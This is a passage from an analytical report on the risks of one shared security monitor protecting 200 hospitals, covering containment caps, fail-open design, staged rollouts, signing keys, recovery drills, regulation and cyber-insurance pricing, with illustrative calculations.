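If the monitor can only advise, a wrong verdict stops work only at hospitals whose staff accept it, and an intruder who breaks into the central system cannot use it to issue commands to any hospital.

Approval takes time, though. An on-call technician might need 20 minutes to wake up, sign in and decide. In that time, ransomware that doubles the number of infected computers every five minutes would spread from one computer to 16. Defender isolated the computer at QNET in 128 seconds. Tired staff may also approve everything. To measure this, a hospital can slip wrong recommendations into the queue and count how many its staff reject.

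When the central monitor can act without limits, a wrong verdict or an intruder's command can reach every member within minutes. A middle arrangement lets the monitor act automatically, but only within limits. For computers that customers run in its cloud, for example, Microsoft recommends that software stop suspicious programs automatically on non-critical machines but only raise an alert for a person to review on production systems.

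A cap limits how many containment actions the monitor can take before it must ask a person. In the laboratory case, a cap of 50 isolations per hospital would not have helped, because each hospital lost only 20 computers. A cap of three would have kept most of the laboratory running, but it would also have stopped the monitor after three computers in a real ransomware attack. It is better to cap the number of computers that a single judgment about one file can isolate across the whole group. If that cap had been ten until an analyst confirmed the judgment, the laboratory mistake would have isolated ten computers instead of 4,000.

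This cap also has a drawback, since an attack through a tampered update, like the one on AOMEI's users, hits many organizations at once and looks much like an ordinary software release. The monitor needs a milder response to use while it waits, such as blocking the outside address that the program contacts.

A cap on the number of commands in the supplier's cloud service prevents accidents but not sabotage, because an intruder who controls the service can raise the cap. Stopping an intruder requires a small controller inside each hospital that counts commands and blocks any over the limit, with settings the supplier cannot change. The group then has to maintain 200 controllers.

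The same controller can enforce a local list of systems that the monitor may not block without approval. The monitor still watches these machines and alerts staff by phone. Attackers who learn which machines are on the list will try to hide on them, so the list should be short; a hospital that lists 300 of its 1,000 computers has mostly switched containment off.

Containment actions should also expire. If an isolation lapses after four hours unless a person renews it, a mistake cannot last all weekend. The isolated computer must track the time limit itself, since an intruder at the center could otherwise extend the isolation forever. Isolating the computer again on the same verdict must require approval, or the mistake will restart every four hours. An attacker can wait for the isolation to expire, so the limit should be longer than the time until somebody checks the computer. An office computer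 isolated at 7 p.m. could stay isolated until staff return at 7 a.m., while a laboratory computer might need a limit of one hour and a technician on call.

The supplier can test all these limits together by using its real command service to order the isolation of 50 test computers, including one on the local list. The hospital's controller should refuse to isolate the listed computer or any computers above the cap, and the rest should reconnect on time.

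### Choosing fail-open or fail-closed

An automated drug cabinet on a hospital ward unlocks when a nurse signs in. If the hospital has the monitor check each sign-in for signs of a stolen account, the cabinet should fail open, meaning it still unlocks after a sign-in when the monitor doesn't respond, because a patient with a severe allergic reaction may need adrenaline within minutes. The risk is theft, but the thief has to be on the ward, the cabinet records who opened it, and staff can count the drugs at the end of the shift.

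The remote-access gateway lets staff and equipment suppliers connect from outside, and criminals anywhere in the world can try to use it. It should fail closed, because failing open would give criminals a reason to knock out the monitor first, for example by flooding its connection with traffic. While the gateway is closed, radiologists cannot read scans from home, so the hospital needs somebody on site who can, or a short list of doctors who can connect with a physical security key.

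The right setting for a system therefore depends on how quickly a blocked user comes to harm and on who could exploit the gap. As a third option, many systems can keep applying the last rules they received, which remain useful against known attacks for some hours.

A fail-open setting may not help if the monitor responds slowly. If the cabinet waits 60 seconds before it treats the monitor as unavailable, a nurse in an emergency will find the cabinet locked. The setting also does nothing when the monitor is available but wrong, or when the monitor's agent crashes the cabinet's own computer, so the cabinet still needs a mechanical key.

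Hospitals often learn how their systems behave in an outage only when one happens. One ward can find out earlier by disconnecting from the monitor on a quiet weekday, with a pharmacist standing by, and trying every door, cabinet and login.

### Staged rollouts

In a staged rollout of an update to the 200 hospitals, the first stage might be 1% of them, or two hospitals. If the supplier catches a fault there, it has hit two hospitals instead of 200. Further stages might bring the total to 20, 100 and finally 200. If each of the first three stages has a 90% chance of revealing a fault that earlier stages missed, the average number of hospitals hit is

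0.9 × 2 + 0.09 × 20 + 0.009 × 100 + 0.001 × 200 = 4.7

The first stage is less likely to catch a fault that appears only on unusual computers. If an update clashes with a laboratory program that ten of the 200 hospitals use, two hospitals chosen at random have about a 10% chance of including at least one of the ten, and twenty hospitals have about a 66% chance. The supplier should therefore choose the first hospitals for their variety, using telemetry to see what each one runs.

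It could also send the first stage to ten computers at every hospital, instead of to all 1,000 computers at two hospitals. Both plans reach 2,000 computers, but the ten-computer plan covers every kind of hospital, and losing ten computers rarely stops a hospital from working. That plan is worse if an intruder has tampered with the update, because one infected computer in each hospital is enough to start 200 break-ins.

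Each stage also delays protection. If the stages begin 0, 4, 12 and 24 hours after release, the average hospital waits about 17 hours. When criminals are attacking ten hospitals a day and succeeding 80% of the time, that wait leads to about 5.7 breaches. The next table compares this plan with two faster ones. The figures for the urgent threat are based on a one-in-50 chance that the supplier, working in a hurry, made a serious mistake in the update. For the routine threat, they are based on criminals attacking one hospital a month and one update in 1,000 being faulty. A breached hospital and a hospital stopped by a bad update are treated as equally harmful.

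| Plan | Hospitals harmed per update, urgent threat | Hospitals harmed per update, routine threat | Chance that a faulty update hits all 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 4.0 | 0.20 | 100% |
| Two hospitals for one hour, then all | 0.8 | 0.02 | 10% |
| Four stages over 24 hours | 5.8 | 0.02 | 0.1% |

An urgent threat can justify skipping the later stages, but rarely the first. The first stage's one-hour delay adds about a third of a breach on average, and crashes usually show up within minutes, although subtler faults may take longer than the table assumes. For routine updates, the two staged plans do equally well on average, but the longer one is better because it is far less likely to stop every hospital.

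Some updates can skip stages with little risk. A new entry on a list of blocked addresses is unlikely to crash a computer, though it can block something important. The supplier can send such a rule to everyone in report-only mode, which records what the rule would have blocked without blocking anything. A rule that matched the laboratory program would produce thousands of matches across 200 hospitals within hours.

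Releasing updates in stages doesn't stop a malicious update that stays dormant. The tampered SolarWinds software waited up to two weeks before contacting its operators, so it would have looked healthy through every stage of a 24-hour plan. Longer stages don't help much, because an intruder can make the code wait longer or act only at one chosen hospital. In the eScan attack, the intruders used one of the company's regional update servers, so the update would have bypassed any earlier stages of the company's release process.

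A builder can test the staged rollout by releasing a harmless update that makes a few agents report themselves as crashed. The rollout should stop automatically, and the supplier should record how many hospitals the update reached before it stopped.

### A second detector and divided keys

A second detector limits the damage from a blind spot only if it collects different evidence. If it reads the first monitor's telemetry, it also misses whatever the first monitor failed to record. A hospital that already has a monitoring agent on every computer can add a sensor that watches traffic inside its network, or send its login records to a separate company. Like any second monitor, this detector should be unable to issue commands.

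A second detector mainly takes staff time, because people have to investigate its false alarms. The 200 hospitals produced 10 million events a day, or 50,000 each. If the detector wrongly flagged one harmless event in 100,000, each hospital would get a false alarm every two days, which a small team could investigate. At one in 1,000, each would get 50 a day, and the team would soon ignore them.

Decoys are cheaper. A hospital can create an administrator's account that nobody uses, or a folder of invented patient records, and raise an alarm if anyone touches it. Legitimate users almost never have a reason to touch a decoy, so nearly every alarm deserves attention, and the method needs neither an AI model nor detection content from the supplier. It misses intruders who never touch a decoy. A hospital can test either method by setting the main monitor to ignore a staged attack and timing how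 long the hospital takes to notice it.

Requiring signatures from more than one key protects against an intruder who wants to send false updates. A supplier signs each update with a secret key, and the agent installs the update only if the signature is valid. The cPGuard attacker needed only one stolen key. A supplier can instead give three keys to separate teams and have agents require signatures from any two of them.

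If an intruder has a 5% chance a year of stealing each key, and the thefts are independent, the chance of getting at least two of the three is about 0.7%. Requiring two of two would lower it to 0.25%, but would block updates whenever either key was unavailable. If each key is unavailable 1% of the time, updates are blocked 2% of the time with two of two and 0.03% of the time with two of three.

These figures are too favorable if one administrator controls the computers that hold all three keys. Keys also don't help if someone tampers with an update before it is signed. SolarWinds itself signed the malicious updates, because intruders had changed the software during the build. The second team should therefore rebuild the update from the source code on separate machines and sign only if the results match.

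Updates, isolation commands and releases from isolation should each have their own keys, so that someone who steals one key cannot do everything. Each hospital should hold a release key that the supplier cannot cancel. To check that agents require more than one signature, the supplier can send a harmless update with only one, which every agent should refuse.

### Recovering and working without the monitor

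Withdrawing a faulty file does not repair the computers it has already disabled, as McAfee's and CrowdStrike's customers found. An agent that keeps its previous detection content and counts failed starts can repair some of them itself by returning to the older version after the second crash, without a network connection or a technician. An attacker who can crash the agent could use this to bring back old rules, so the agent should report every return to an older version.

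In August 2025, Microsoft released Quick Machine Recovery, a repair tool built into Windows. When a computer can't start, it enters a small recovery system, where the tool can download a fix. In November 2025, the tool worked over wired networks, and support for companies' Wi-Fi was still to come, according to Microsoft's *Preparing for what's next* (2025). It is on by default in home editions, and administrators decide whether to use it in business editions. If it had repaired 900 of a hospital's 1,000 computers after an outage like CrowdStrike's, five technicians would have needed about 10 hours each to fix the rest, instead of 100 hours each to fix them all. But it also gives a single company another central channel for changing a great many computers.

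Even with a quick repair, a hospital has to work for hours without its computers or its monitor. Staff who have practiced will manage better, and a drill shows what the written plan leaves out, such as who can print a list of current patients when the network is down. A useful drill lasts a whole shift, because most problems with paper records occur at the handover and when staff type them up afterwards.

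A separate drill should cover the case where the computers work but the hospital has to switch off the monitor. Users of Kaseya and N-able had to do without their management tools after warnings of flaws, so a hospital needs to know who may order the shutdown at night, how to do it, and which other defenses remain. The drill can include a staged attack to measure how much longer detection takes without the monitor.

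The 200 hospitals should also rehearse together, because a hospital that practices alone will usually assume that it can send patients or blood samples to its neighbor. To remove that assumption, every hospital in one region can act as if it were down on the same afternoon. This takes staff time and probably means postponing some appointments, so a region might do it once a year.

### What suppliers changed after July 2024

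On July 25, 2024, six days after the outage, CrowdStrike added a check to stop the faulty component from reading past the end of its list. It also started releasing its rules in stages and hired two outside companies to review its code and release process, according to its *Executive Summary* (2024). CrowdStrike's promises do not require any other supplier to do the same.

Microsoft's requirements affect many more suppliers. Since April 1, 2025, antivirus companies have had to meet version 3.0 of the Microsoft Virus Initiative to keep their signing rights for Windows antivirus drivers, the parts of their software that run in the kernel. Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) requires them to release updates gradually through a series of groups, watch for problems and test their incident response plans. Microsoft says they also need a yearly certificate from an independent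 laboratory. CrowdStrike says it meets all the new standards. Total Defense, a smaller antivirus company, has published a four-stage process of internal testing, a limited pilot, a gradual rollout that depends on how the updated computers behave, and broad release.

Losing those rights would be a severe penalty for a company whose product depends on a driver. But Microsoft's announcement sets no minimum size or duration for the stages, so a supplier could comply with very short ones. The requirements also apply to Windows antivirus software, and a service that only locks cloud accounts may not need a driver. Microsoft competes with the companies it regulates this way. It says customers of its own product, Defender, can stage updates, apply them less often to critical servers and return to an earlier version.

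Microsoft's Windows endpoint security platform also lets antivirus software run outside the kernel, in user mode like an ordinary program, so a bug can crash the antivirus program but not the whole computer. Selected suppliers began testing it in a private preview in mid-2025, and it was still in preview that November. Microsoft still allows kernel drivers, so suppliers don't have to switch.

Moving security software out of the Windows kernel is also hard. Sophos has five kernel drivers, one of which Windows requires from any antivirus product that replaces Defender. Of the other four, two intercept files and programs and two intercept network traffic, and Sophos would need substitutes for all of them. Until suppliers move, Windows relies on signing and testing their drivers, which the Windows specialist Pavel Yosifovich described to Geller as "not bulletproof".

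If a hospital's security agent ran outside the kernel, a fault like CrowdStrike's would fail open, leaving the computers running but unprotected until somebody noticed. The move would not change what happens after a wrong verdict or a break-in, because the agent must still be able to block files and isolate computers.

In 2026, Microsoft also began sending updates for the detection-and-response part of Defender for Endpoint separately from the monthly Windows updates, starting with Windows 10 in late May. Help Net Security's *Microsoft changes how Defender for Endpoint EDR updates are delivered on Windows* (2026) reports that the company expected to finish the change by the fall, and that customers who receive updates through Microsoft's service don't need to do anything. Separate updates let Microsoft fix a fault sooner, but a hospital that tests each month's Windows updates before installing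 them now has to test these updates too, or accept them untested.

### Which rules bind a shared monitor

The strictest rules on suppliers are in finance. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and investment firms since January 2025. They remain fully accountable for the technology they buy and must make and test plans for leaving a supplier. For critical suppliers, they must run the test at least once a year, according to FinTech Global's *DORA CTPPs explained* (2026). Of these rules, this testing requirement comes closest to requiring a bank to practise working without its shared monitor.

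European supervisors also oversee some suppliers directly. They select suppliers based on how much damage a large failure would do, how important the supplier's customers are, how far the sector relies on it and how easily customers could replace it. ESMA's *List of designated CTPPs* (2025), which the EU's securities markets authority published with its banking and insurance counterparts, names 19 companies, including Microsoft, Google Cloud and Amazon Web Services. Supervisors can recommend changes to these companies and publicly disclose a refusal to follow the recommendations. As a last resort, they can require financial firms to stop using the service, as Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025) explains. Customers' duties don't change under this oversight, though some suppliers may argue that it makes customers' own audits unnecessary.

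Neither CrowdStrike nor Cloudflare is on the DORA list of critical third-party providers, which came out on November 18, 2025. Cloudflare had a worldwide outage lasting hours that same day. According to A-Team Insight's *DORA CTPP List Published, But Who's Missing?*, the cause was a faulty configuration change in the system Cloudflare uses to manage automated traffic for its customers, which is itself a kind of shared monitor. The supervisors may have thought security products easier to replace than a cloud provider. But changing suppliers takes months and a bad update can stop a bank in minutes, so even a supplier that is easy to replace can stop many banks at once. The supervisors revise the list every year.

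| Measure | Whom it binds | What it does not cover |
|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike's new checks | CrowdStrike, by its own choice | Every other supplier |
| Microsoft Virus Initiative 3.0 | Suppliers of antivirus drivers for Windows | Wrong verdicts, misuse of containment actions, and monitors without drivers |
| DORA's duties on customers | Financial firms in the EU, for all their technology suppliers | Hospitals, water companies and other sectors |
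| DORA's direct oversight | The 19 listed companies | CrowdStrike, Cloudflare and most security specialists |

Hospitals in the EU come under a different law, the NIS2 directive, which requires them to manage risks from their suppliers. It also covers companies that run security services for others, so a shared monitor's operator can have its own duties. The directive leaves much of the detail to national law and does not set a cap on isolations or a number of rollout stages. A group of 200 hospitals that wants verdict caps, expiry times, a release key and a minimum first stage will have to write them into its contract, along with the right to test each one. Buying together should help, since a supplier can more easily refuse such terms to one hospital than to 200.

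## Comparing the arrangements: a worked assessment

Before the 200 hospitals negotiate safeguards, they have to decide how much to share. They could defend themselves separately, join one monitor that detects attacks and acts at every hospital, or split into two groups of 100 with an unrelated monitor for each. They could also choose *local action*, in which they pool data and warnings but each hospital runs its own detector and has its own staff respond.

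All the inputs are illustrative. Criminals attack the hospitals one after another, and at each hospital the defense has a 0.2 chance of noticing in time, whoever runs it. In one campaign out of 20, the shared part of the defense fails. A monitor then cannot recognize the attack at any member. For local action, failure means the criminals change their method between victims, so warnings are useless and each hospital has only its own 0.2 chance. Local staff are also slow to act on a warning, so ten more hospitals are hit each time. The 4 and 160 in the arithmetic come from the early-warning model.

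| Arrangement | Arithmetic | Average breaches per campaign | Chance that all 200 fall | Hospitals that one faulty update reaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate defense | 0.8 × 200 | 160 | Almost none | No shared update |
| One monitor | 0.95 × 4 + 0.05 × 200 | 13.8 | 5% | 200 |
| Two monitors | 2 × (0.95 × 4 + 0.05 × 100) | 17.6 | 0.25% | 100 |
| Local action | 0.95 × (4 + 10) + 0.05 × 160 | 21.3 | Almost none | 2, with a staged rollout |

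Any form of sharing prevents about 140 breaches per campaign, and the three shared arrangements differ from one another by fewer than eight. A single monitor would have to miss about 80% of campaigns for separate defense to do as well. The hospitals should therefore worry more about failing to share than about how they share.

Judging local action only by the chance that all 200 hospitals fall makes it look safer than it is. Under local action, bad campaigns happen as often as the single monitor fails completely, and about 160 hospitals still fall in them, while about 40 stay open.

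### Adding faulty updates

The comparison in the table's last column is unfair because the monitors can use staged rollouts too. Suppose there is one campaign a year, each supplier sends one faulty update every ten years, and a stopped hospital counts the same as a breached one. A fault that reaches all 200 hospitals adds an average of 20 stoppages a year, which raises the single monitor's total from 13.8 to 33.8. Two monitors also add 20, because faults come twice as often but each reaches half as many hospitals, so their total is 37.6. Local action with a staged rollout totals 21.5, now the lowest of the three.

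If the single monitor also catches faults at the first two hospitals, its total drops to 14.0 and it is the best again. A staged rollout therefore improves the average much more than a second supplier does, though it does little to prevent wrong verdicts and break-ins.

### Changing the inputs

| Change to the inputs | Separate | One monitor | Two monitors | Local action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 160 | 13.8 | 17.6 | 21.3 |
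| Criminals attack all 200 at once | 160 | 162 | 162 | 160 |
| Shared defense fails in 25% of campaigns | 160 | 53 | 56 | 50.5 |
| Forty more hospitals fall while local staff respond | 160 | 13.8 | 17.6 | 49.8 |

When the criminals attack everyone at once, warnings come too late, so the outcome depends on how well each hospital detects the attack. If the monitor raised the chance of noticing from 0.2 to 0.8, the average under a simultaneous attack would fall from 162 to 48, even with the blind spot. A hospital group that fears such an attack should ask suppliers for evidence that they can detect and contain it within minutes, and give less weight to how many other members a supplier has.

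A larger blind spot hurts the single monitor more than it hurts local action, and the two perform equally well when the shared defense fails in 20% of campaigns. The speed of local staff matters more than the size of the blind spot. Local action does better on average only if criminals breach at most about two more hospitals while staff respond. If criminals attack ten hospitals a day and breach eight, staff have about six hours to respond.

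Two monitors never do better than one on average, because each group learns only from its own members. If both run on the same AI model and share its blind spot, an average of 17.6 hospitals still fall, but the chance that all 200 fall goes back up to 5%. The hospitals would then be paying for a second supplier and be worse off than with one. Likewise, if all 200 local detectors ran one model with a 5% blind spot, an average of 23.3 hospitals would fall, and the chance that all 200 fall would be 5%.

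The biggest improvement comes from letting the two monitors exchange warnings. Suppose a monitor that cannot recognize an attack can still block it once the other monitor sends the attacker's address. All 200 hospitals then fall only if both monitors are blind. If one is blind, the other still notices when the criminals reach its hospitals, after about nine breaches on average. The overall average is

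0.9025 × 4 + 0.095 × 9 + 0.0025 × 200 = 5.0

This is lower than for any of the four arrangements as first described. It assumes that the exchange is instant and that the warning still works at the next hospital. Keeping weak local detection alongside a single monitor does nearly as well, with the average of 6.2 calculated earlier.

### When no neighbor can take the patients

Counting breaches treats the hundredth closed hospital as no worse than the first, although patients of the hundredth have far fewer places to go. Dameff, Tully and colleagues (2023), in *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US*, studied two urban emergency departments during a month-long ransomware attack on a neighboring health system. Visits rose 15%, from 6,114 before the attack to 7,039 during the attack and recovery. More ambulances arrived, patients waited longer,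 and more of them left without seeing a doctor.

Suppose each open hospital can take 15% more patients than usual, and every breached hospital closes at the same time. If *k* hospitals close, the number of hospitals' worth of patients with nowhere to go is

*k* − 0.15 × (200 − *k*)

or zero if that is negative. With 26 closures, the other hospitals can just about take everyone. With 52 closures, 30 hospitals' worth of patients have no place, and with 200 closures, all of them. Doubling the closures from 26 to 52 raises the loss from nothing to 30, so the loss grows faster than the number of members affected.

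| Arrangement | Hospitals closed in a bad campaign | How often | Hospitals' worth of patients with no place, averaged over all campaigns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate defense | About 160 | Every campaign | 154 |
| One monitor | 200 | 5% | 10.0 |
| Two monitors | About 104, or all 200 | 9.5%, or 0.25% | 9.1 |
| Local action | About 160 | 5% | 7.8 |

The ranking of the three shared arrangements has reversed, and local action now ranks first. It allows the most breaches of the three, but most of them come in small campaigns, when neighboring hospitals can take the extra patients. Its lead is small and depends on the inputs. If open hospitals could take a third more patients, two monitors would do as well as local action. If local staff were so slow that 23 more hospitals were breached each time, local action would lose its lead over the single monitor.

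The formula also simplifies by assuming that patients can travel anywhere and that a breached hospital always closes. *Characteristics of short-term acute care hospitals that experienced a ransomware attack* reports that nearly 75% of ransomware attacks on US hospitals affected patient care in some way, so some did not. A shared technical failure doesn't always close a hospital either. In *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, which found disruptions at 759 hospitals, 58.5% of the affected services were nonclinical or impossible to categorize. On the other hand, the formula gives a patient with a heart attack the same weight as one who could wait a week.

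### Hospitals with no defense of their own

Local action depends on having local staff. Suppose the 200 organizations are small rural hospitals, each with one daytime technician and a 0.02 chance of noticing an attack. If they defend themselves separately, 196 are breached per campaign. Pooling warnings helps less than before, because the first detection usually comes late. In an ordinary campaign, about 48 hospitals are breached before anyone notices and ten more are breached while staff respond. The average across all campaigns is about 65.

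A monitor that brings its own detection still averages 13.8. It also leaves far fewer patients without a place than local action would, because small hospitals that respond slowly lose too many neighbors even in an ordinary campaign. For these hospitals, the monitor is better on both measures, and a 5% chance of total failure is reasonable to accept. A rural hospital that stays out to avoid a monoculture gives up protection against ordinary attacks, which are much more common than a supplier's collapse.

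The gap between large and small organizations may also be growing. *Cyber insurance unpacked* (Currat, Perry and Yong, 2026), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements and the International Association of Insurance Supervisors, warns that well-resourced firms may get advanced AI defenses first while smaller ones lag. A shared monitor is the most realistic way for a small hospital to get these defenses at about the same time as large firms.

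This argument applies to hospitals that lack a defense, so it gives a large teaching hospital no reason to dismiss its own night shift. The best arrangement for a mixed group is probably the one suggested earlier, with a shared monitor for everyone and independent detection at the members that can run it.

### What an insurer would charge

Insurers have to price simultaneous losses differently from scattered ones. They use the term *accumulation* for the danger that one event will cause claims on many policies at once. *Modeling and Pricing Cyber Insurance* (2022) separates independent risks, such as one company's internal error, from systematic risks that many companies share because they use the same software. Ordinary insurance works for independent risks because the total claims of a large group are predictable. A shared monitor removes many of its members' independent risks but adds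 a smaller systematic one.

Böhme and Kataria (2006), in *On the Limits of Cyber-Insurance*, asked when a market for such insurance can exist. They distinguished correlation within a firm, where many of its computers fail together, from correlation across the firms an insurer covers. Correlation within a firm makes its losses larger and less predictable, which affects its decision to buy insurance. Correlation across firms affects the price, because the insurer must be able to pay everyone at once. An attack by an employee has high correlation within the firm and low correlation across firms, according to Cybersecurity Wiki's *Models and Measures for Correlation in Cyber-Insurance*, a summary of their companion paper. Böhme and Kataria concluded that insurance suits such risks best.

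With a single monitor for all 200 hospitals, computer failures are highly correlated both within each hospital and across hospitals. When the monitor fails, each hospital loses most of its computers, so each would want insurance, but an insurer that covered the whole group would have to pay 200 claims at once.

An illustrative insurance premium shows what this costs. It assumes one campaign a year and a loss of $10 million for each breached hospital, close to the average cost of a US data breach in 2025 that Currat and colleagues cite. The insurer charges its average annual loss plus 10% a year on the capital it holds in reserve. That reserve is enough to cover its losses in all but one year in 200, the standard used in European insurance rules.

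| Arrangement | Average hospitals breached a year | Hospitals breached in the one-in-200-year case | Reserve beyond the average, in hospitals | Premium per hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate defense | 160 | 174 | 14 | $8.1 million |
| One monitor | 13.8 | 200 | 186 | $1.6 million |
| Two monitors | 17.6 | 116 | 98 | $1.4 million |
| Local action | 21.3 | 167 | 146 | $1.8 million |

Two monitors require the smallest insurer's reserve, although they came second on both earlier measures. One monitor had the best average result, and local action was best for patients. No calculation can settle which arrangement is best until the hospitals and their regulators decide which loss they most want to avoid.

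Dividing the hospitals between two monitors cuts the one-in-200-year loss by 42%. A commercial model gives a similar figure for cloud providers. In *Reducing Cyber Catastrophe Risk*, Asiedu, Fullam and colleagues estimated that an insurer could cut such losses by 37% if it spread its customers across technology suppliers, for example by insuring some that rely only on Amazon's cloud and others that rely only on Microsoft's. Spreading customers across countries cut the losses by 2%, because companies everywhere use the same few suppliers. The researchers work for CyberCube, which sells the model to insurers, and their result depends on the model's assumptions about events that have hardly ever happened.

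In the same model, members can do little by themselves to limit their losses when a supplier stops working. Better patching, divided networks and good backups together cut the modeled loss from widespread ransomware by 80%, but the loss from a widespread outage by only 22%.

### Spreading customers across cloud providers

Dividing customers equally among suppliers is rarely an insurer's best choice. In *Cloud failure and cyber insurance*, Lopez and Nkameni (2026) worked out how an insurer should spread its customers among cloud providers. They separated an ordinary regime, in which interruptions hit customers more or less independently, from a stressed regime, in which one provider fails for all its customers at once. Insurers have records of ordinary interruptions but almost none of a massive cloud failure, so Lopez and Nkameni treated the failure as a scenario instead of trying to estimate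 its probability.

The insurer chooses how much of its customers' business should depend on each provider, written as a list of amounts **w**. The best list has the smallest value of

½ **w**′Σ**w** + λ**m**′**w**

The first term measures how much ordinary claims vary, using a table Σ of how interruptions at different providers tend to occur together. In the second term, **m** gives the loss per unit of business if a provider fails completely, and λ is the weight the insurer gives to such a failure. The total amount of business and the expected ordinary loss are fixed in advance.

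Lopez and Nkameni tried this on 5,000 invented small and medium-sized companies and five providers. The best spread was unequal, and in most runs it gave the largest share to the provider most likely to be interrupted, which had an 81% chance of interruption each year. This is because the model sets premiums in proportion to expected losses, so the least reliable provider brings in the most money in ordinary years. A higher λ discouraged such concentration but reduced ordinary profit.

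The probabilities are assumptions rather than measurements of real companies. An insurer would spread customers across monitors in its own interest, which could leave many of them on an unreliable monitor as long as their premiums cover the ordinary claims. Dividing the hospitals equally between monitors would not suit them either. If one of two monitors has a much smaller blind spot, it should probably serve more than half of the hospitals.

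The simulation also supports keeping a local fallback. In one version, companies whose backup plans started before the service returned lost about 15% less than the others, even though their outages lasted twice as long on average. The service was out for an average of two days, and backup plans, where companies had them, took an average of 2.1 days to start, so many came too late to help. A fallback that takes two days to start would do little for a hospital's patients on the first night.

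### Who bears the tail loss

Most of the loss in a disaster would fall on the members and the people they serve. Currat and colleagues cite an estimate that about 99% of the world's economic losses from cyber incidents are uninsured. Between 60% and 70% of large companies in North America and Europe buy cyber insurance, but only 10% to 20% of small and medium-sized ones do.

Suppose all 200 hospitals are hit and lose $10 million each, or $2 billion in total. If 15% of them have policies that pay up to $5 million, insurers pay $150 million, none of it to patients harmed by delayed surgery, and the hospitals must cover the other $1.85 billion. Some would close wards or ask the government for money.

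A hospital may also have less insurance cover than it expects. Some policies don't cover losses caused by a supplier's failure, and those that do often cover only named suppliers. Policies commonly exclude war and hostile acts by states, so an insurer may dispute a claim after an attack like the one on SolarWinds. NotPetya, destructive software that spread from Ukraine in 2017, caused more than $10 billion in damage by one estimate, and insurers have covered about $3 billion.

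Insurers pass much of their own risk to reinsurers, the companies that insure them, and this concentrates the risk again. The five largest reinsurers accounted for 62% of cyber premiums in 2025, according to figures that Currat and colleagues cite. The Geneva Association (2023), an insurance research group, cites a Lloyd's scenario in which an attack on a payment system costs the world economy $3.5 trillion, and concludes that insurers cannot deal with such losses alone. The loss in that scenario is more than 200 times the $15.3 billion in premiums that the whole cyber insurance market collected in 2024.

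Several governments back terrorism insurance pools that cover some cyberattacks. The British, French and Spanish pools cover only physical damage from a cyberattack, and the American program requires the government to certify an attack as terrorism. An accidental error in a monitor's update would not normally qualify.

### Why a sensible choice for one hospital can be wrong for the region

A hospital board considering only its own risk would sensibly choose the single monitor, because its chance of a breach per campaign is 6.9% with one monitor, 8.8% with two and 10.7% with local action. But if every board does the same, the region gets an arrangement that leaves more patients without a place than any other except separate defense.

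Each board considers the closure of its own hospital, but not that neighboring hospitals could no longer send patients there. If it pays for an independent detector, most of the benefit goes to other hospitals, as in the earlier example of the analysts. As with Kleinberg and Raghavan's hiring firms, each choice is sensible on its own, but the group ends up worse off.

The board also has little reason to care how bad the worst case is once it would bankrupt the hospital. A hospital that would be insolvent after losing $10 million loses no more if its neighbors are closed too. Taxpayers and the neighbors' patients bear the additional losses.

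The supplier's incentive is even weaker. A supplier that pays only for repairs, as McAfee offered to do in 2010, gains from every new member but bears only part of the damage when they all stop operating.

Lopez and Nkameni cite an ESMA study that found outsourcing to cloud providers makes the whole system safer only if the providers are significantly more resilient than individual firms. Likewise, a monitor that is only slightly better than each hospital's own defense isn't enough to make the hospitals safer as a group, even though every board would be right to join.

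### What buyers, insurers and regulators can do

The hospitals can start by choosing together, since no single board will pay for protection that mostly benefits others. They could put 1% of their monitoring budgets into a common fund for independent detection at a few large hospitals. Before signing, each hospital should also ask its insurance broker whether its policy names the monitor's supplier and covers accidental faults as well as attacks.

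Insurers are well placed to see concentration because they cover customers of many suppliers. They should ask each applicant which monitor it uses and, if the supplier will say, which AI model the monitor runs on. They can then add up their exposure to each monitor and model and limit it. But a limit protects only the insurer. If an insurer refuses a hospital because too many of its customers already use the same monitor, the hospital keeps the risk and the region is no safer. A discount for hospitals that keep a tested fallback or an independent detector would reduce the risk itself.

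Insurers can also pass on what they learn from claims. Woods and Simpson (2018), in *Monte Carlo methods to investigate how aggregated cyber insurance claims data*, simulated four companies with one insurer that told them which weaknesses attackers had exploited. Sharing this information could raise every company's net revenue, especially when the companies spent little on security or knew little about the attackers, but only if their defenses differed. If all four defend against the same things, the others learn less from an attack on one. The 200 hospitals would therefore learn more from pooled records if their defenses differed.

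Regulators can act on the losses that neither buyers nor insurers count. A health regulator could record which monitor each emergency department uses and look for regions where they all use the same one. If two monitors serve the country, mixing them within each region is better than assigning one to each region. Suppose there are 20 regions with ten hospitals each, a monitor failure closes 100 hospitals, and patients cannot travel to another region. If each region uses a single monitor, ten regions lose all their hospitals and their patients have nowhere to go. If the monitors are mixed, half the hospitals in each region stay open, and together they can take about 15 closed hospitals' worth of patients, starting with the most urgent.

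Financial supervisors already run exercises for comparable disasters. In 2022, the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority asked insurers to estimate their losses from a cloud outage, a mass theft of data and widespread ransomware, according to Currat and colleagues. A monitor that isolates every customer's computers would be a natural fourth scenario. Hospitals could run the same exercise, estimating the effect on patients instead of financial losses.

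Governments may have to cover the losses that remain, but promising to pay could make hospitals and suppliers less careful. Currat and colleagues recommend that governments define their role in advance, leave private insurers with part of the risk and require strong security standards in return. For a shared monitor, those standards could include a staged rollout, a way for each hospital to release its own computers, and sharing warnings with rival suppliers.
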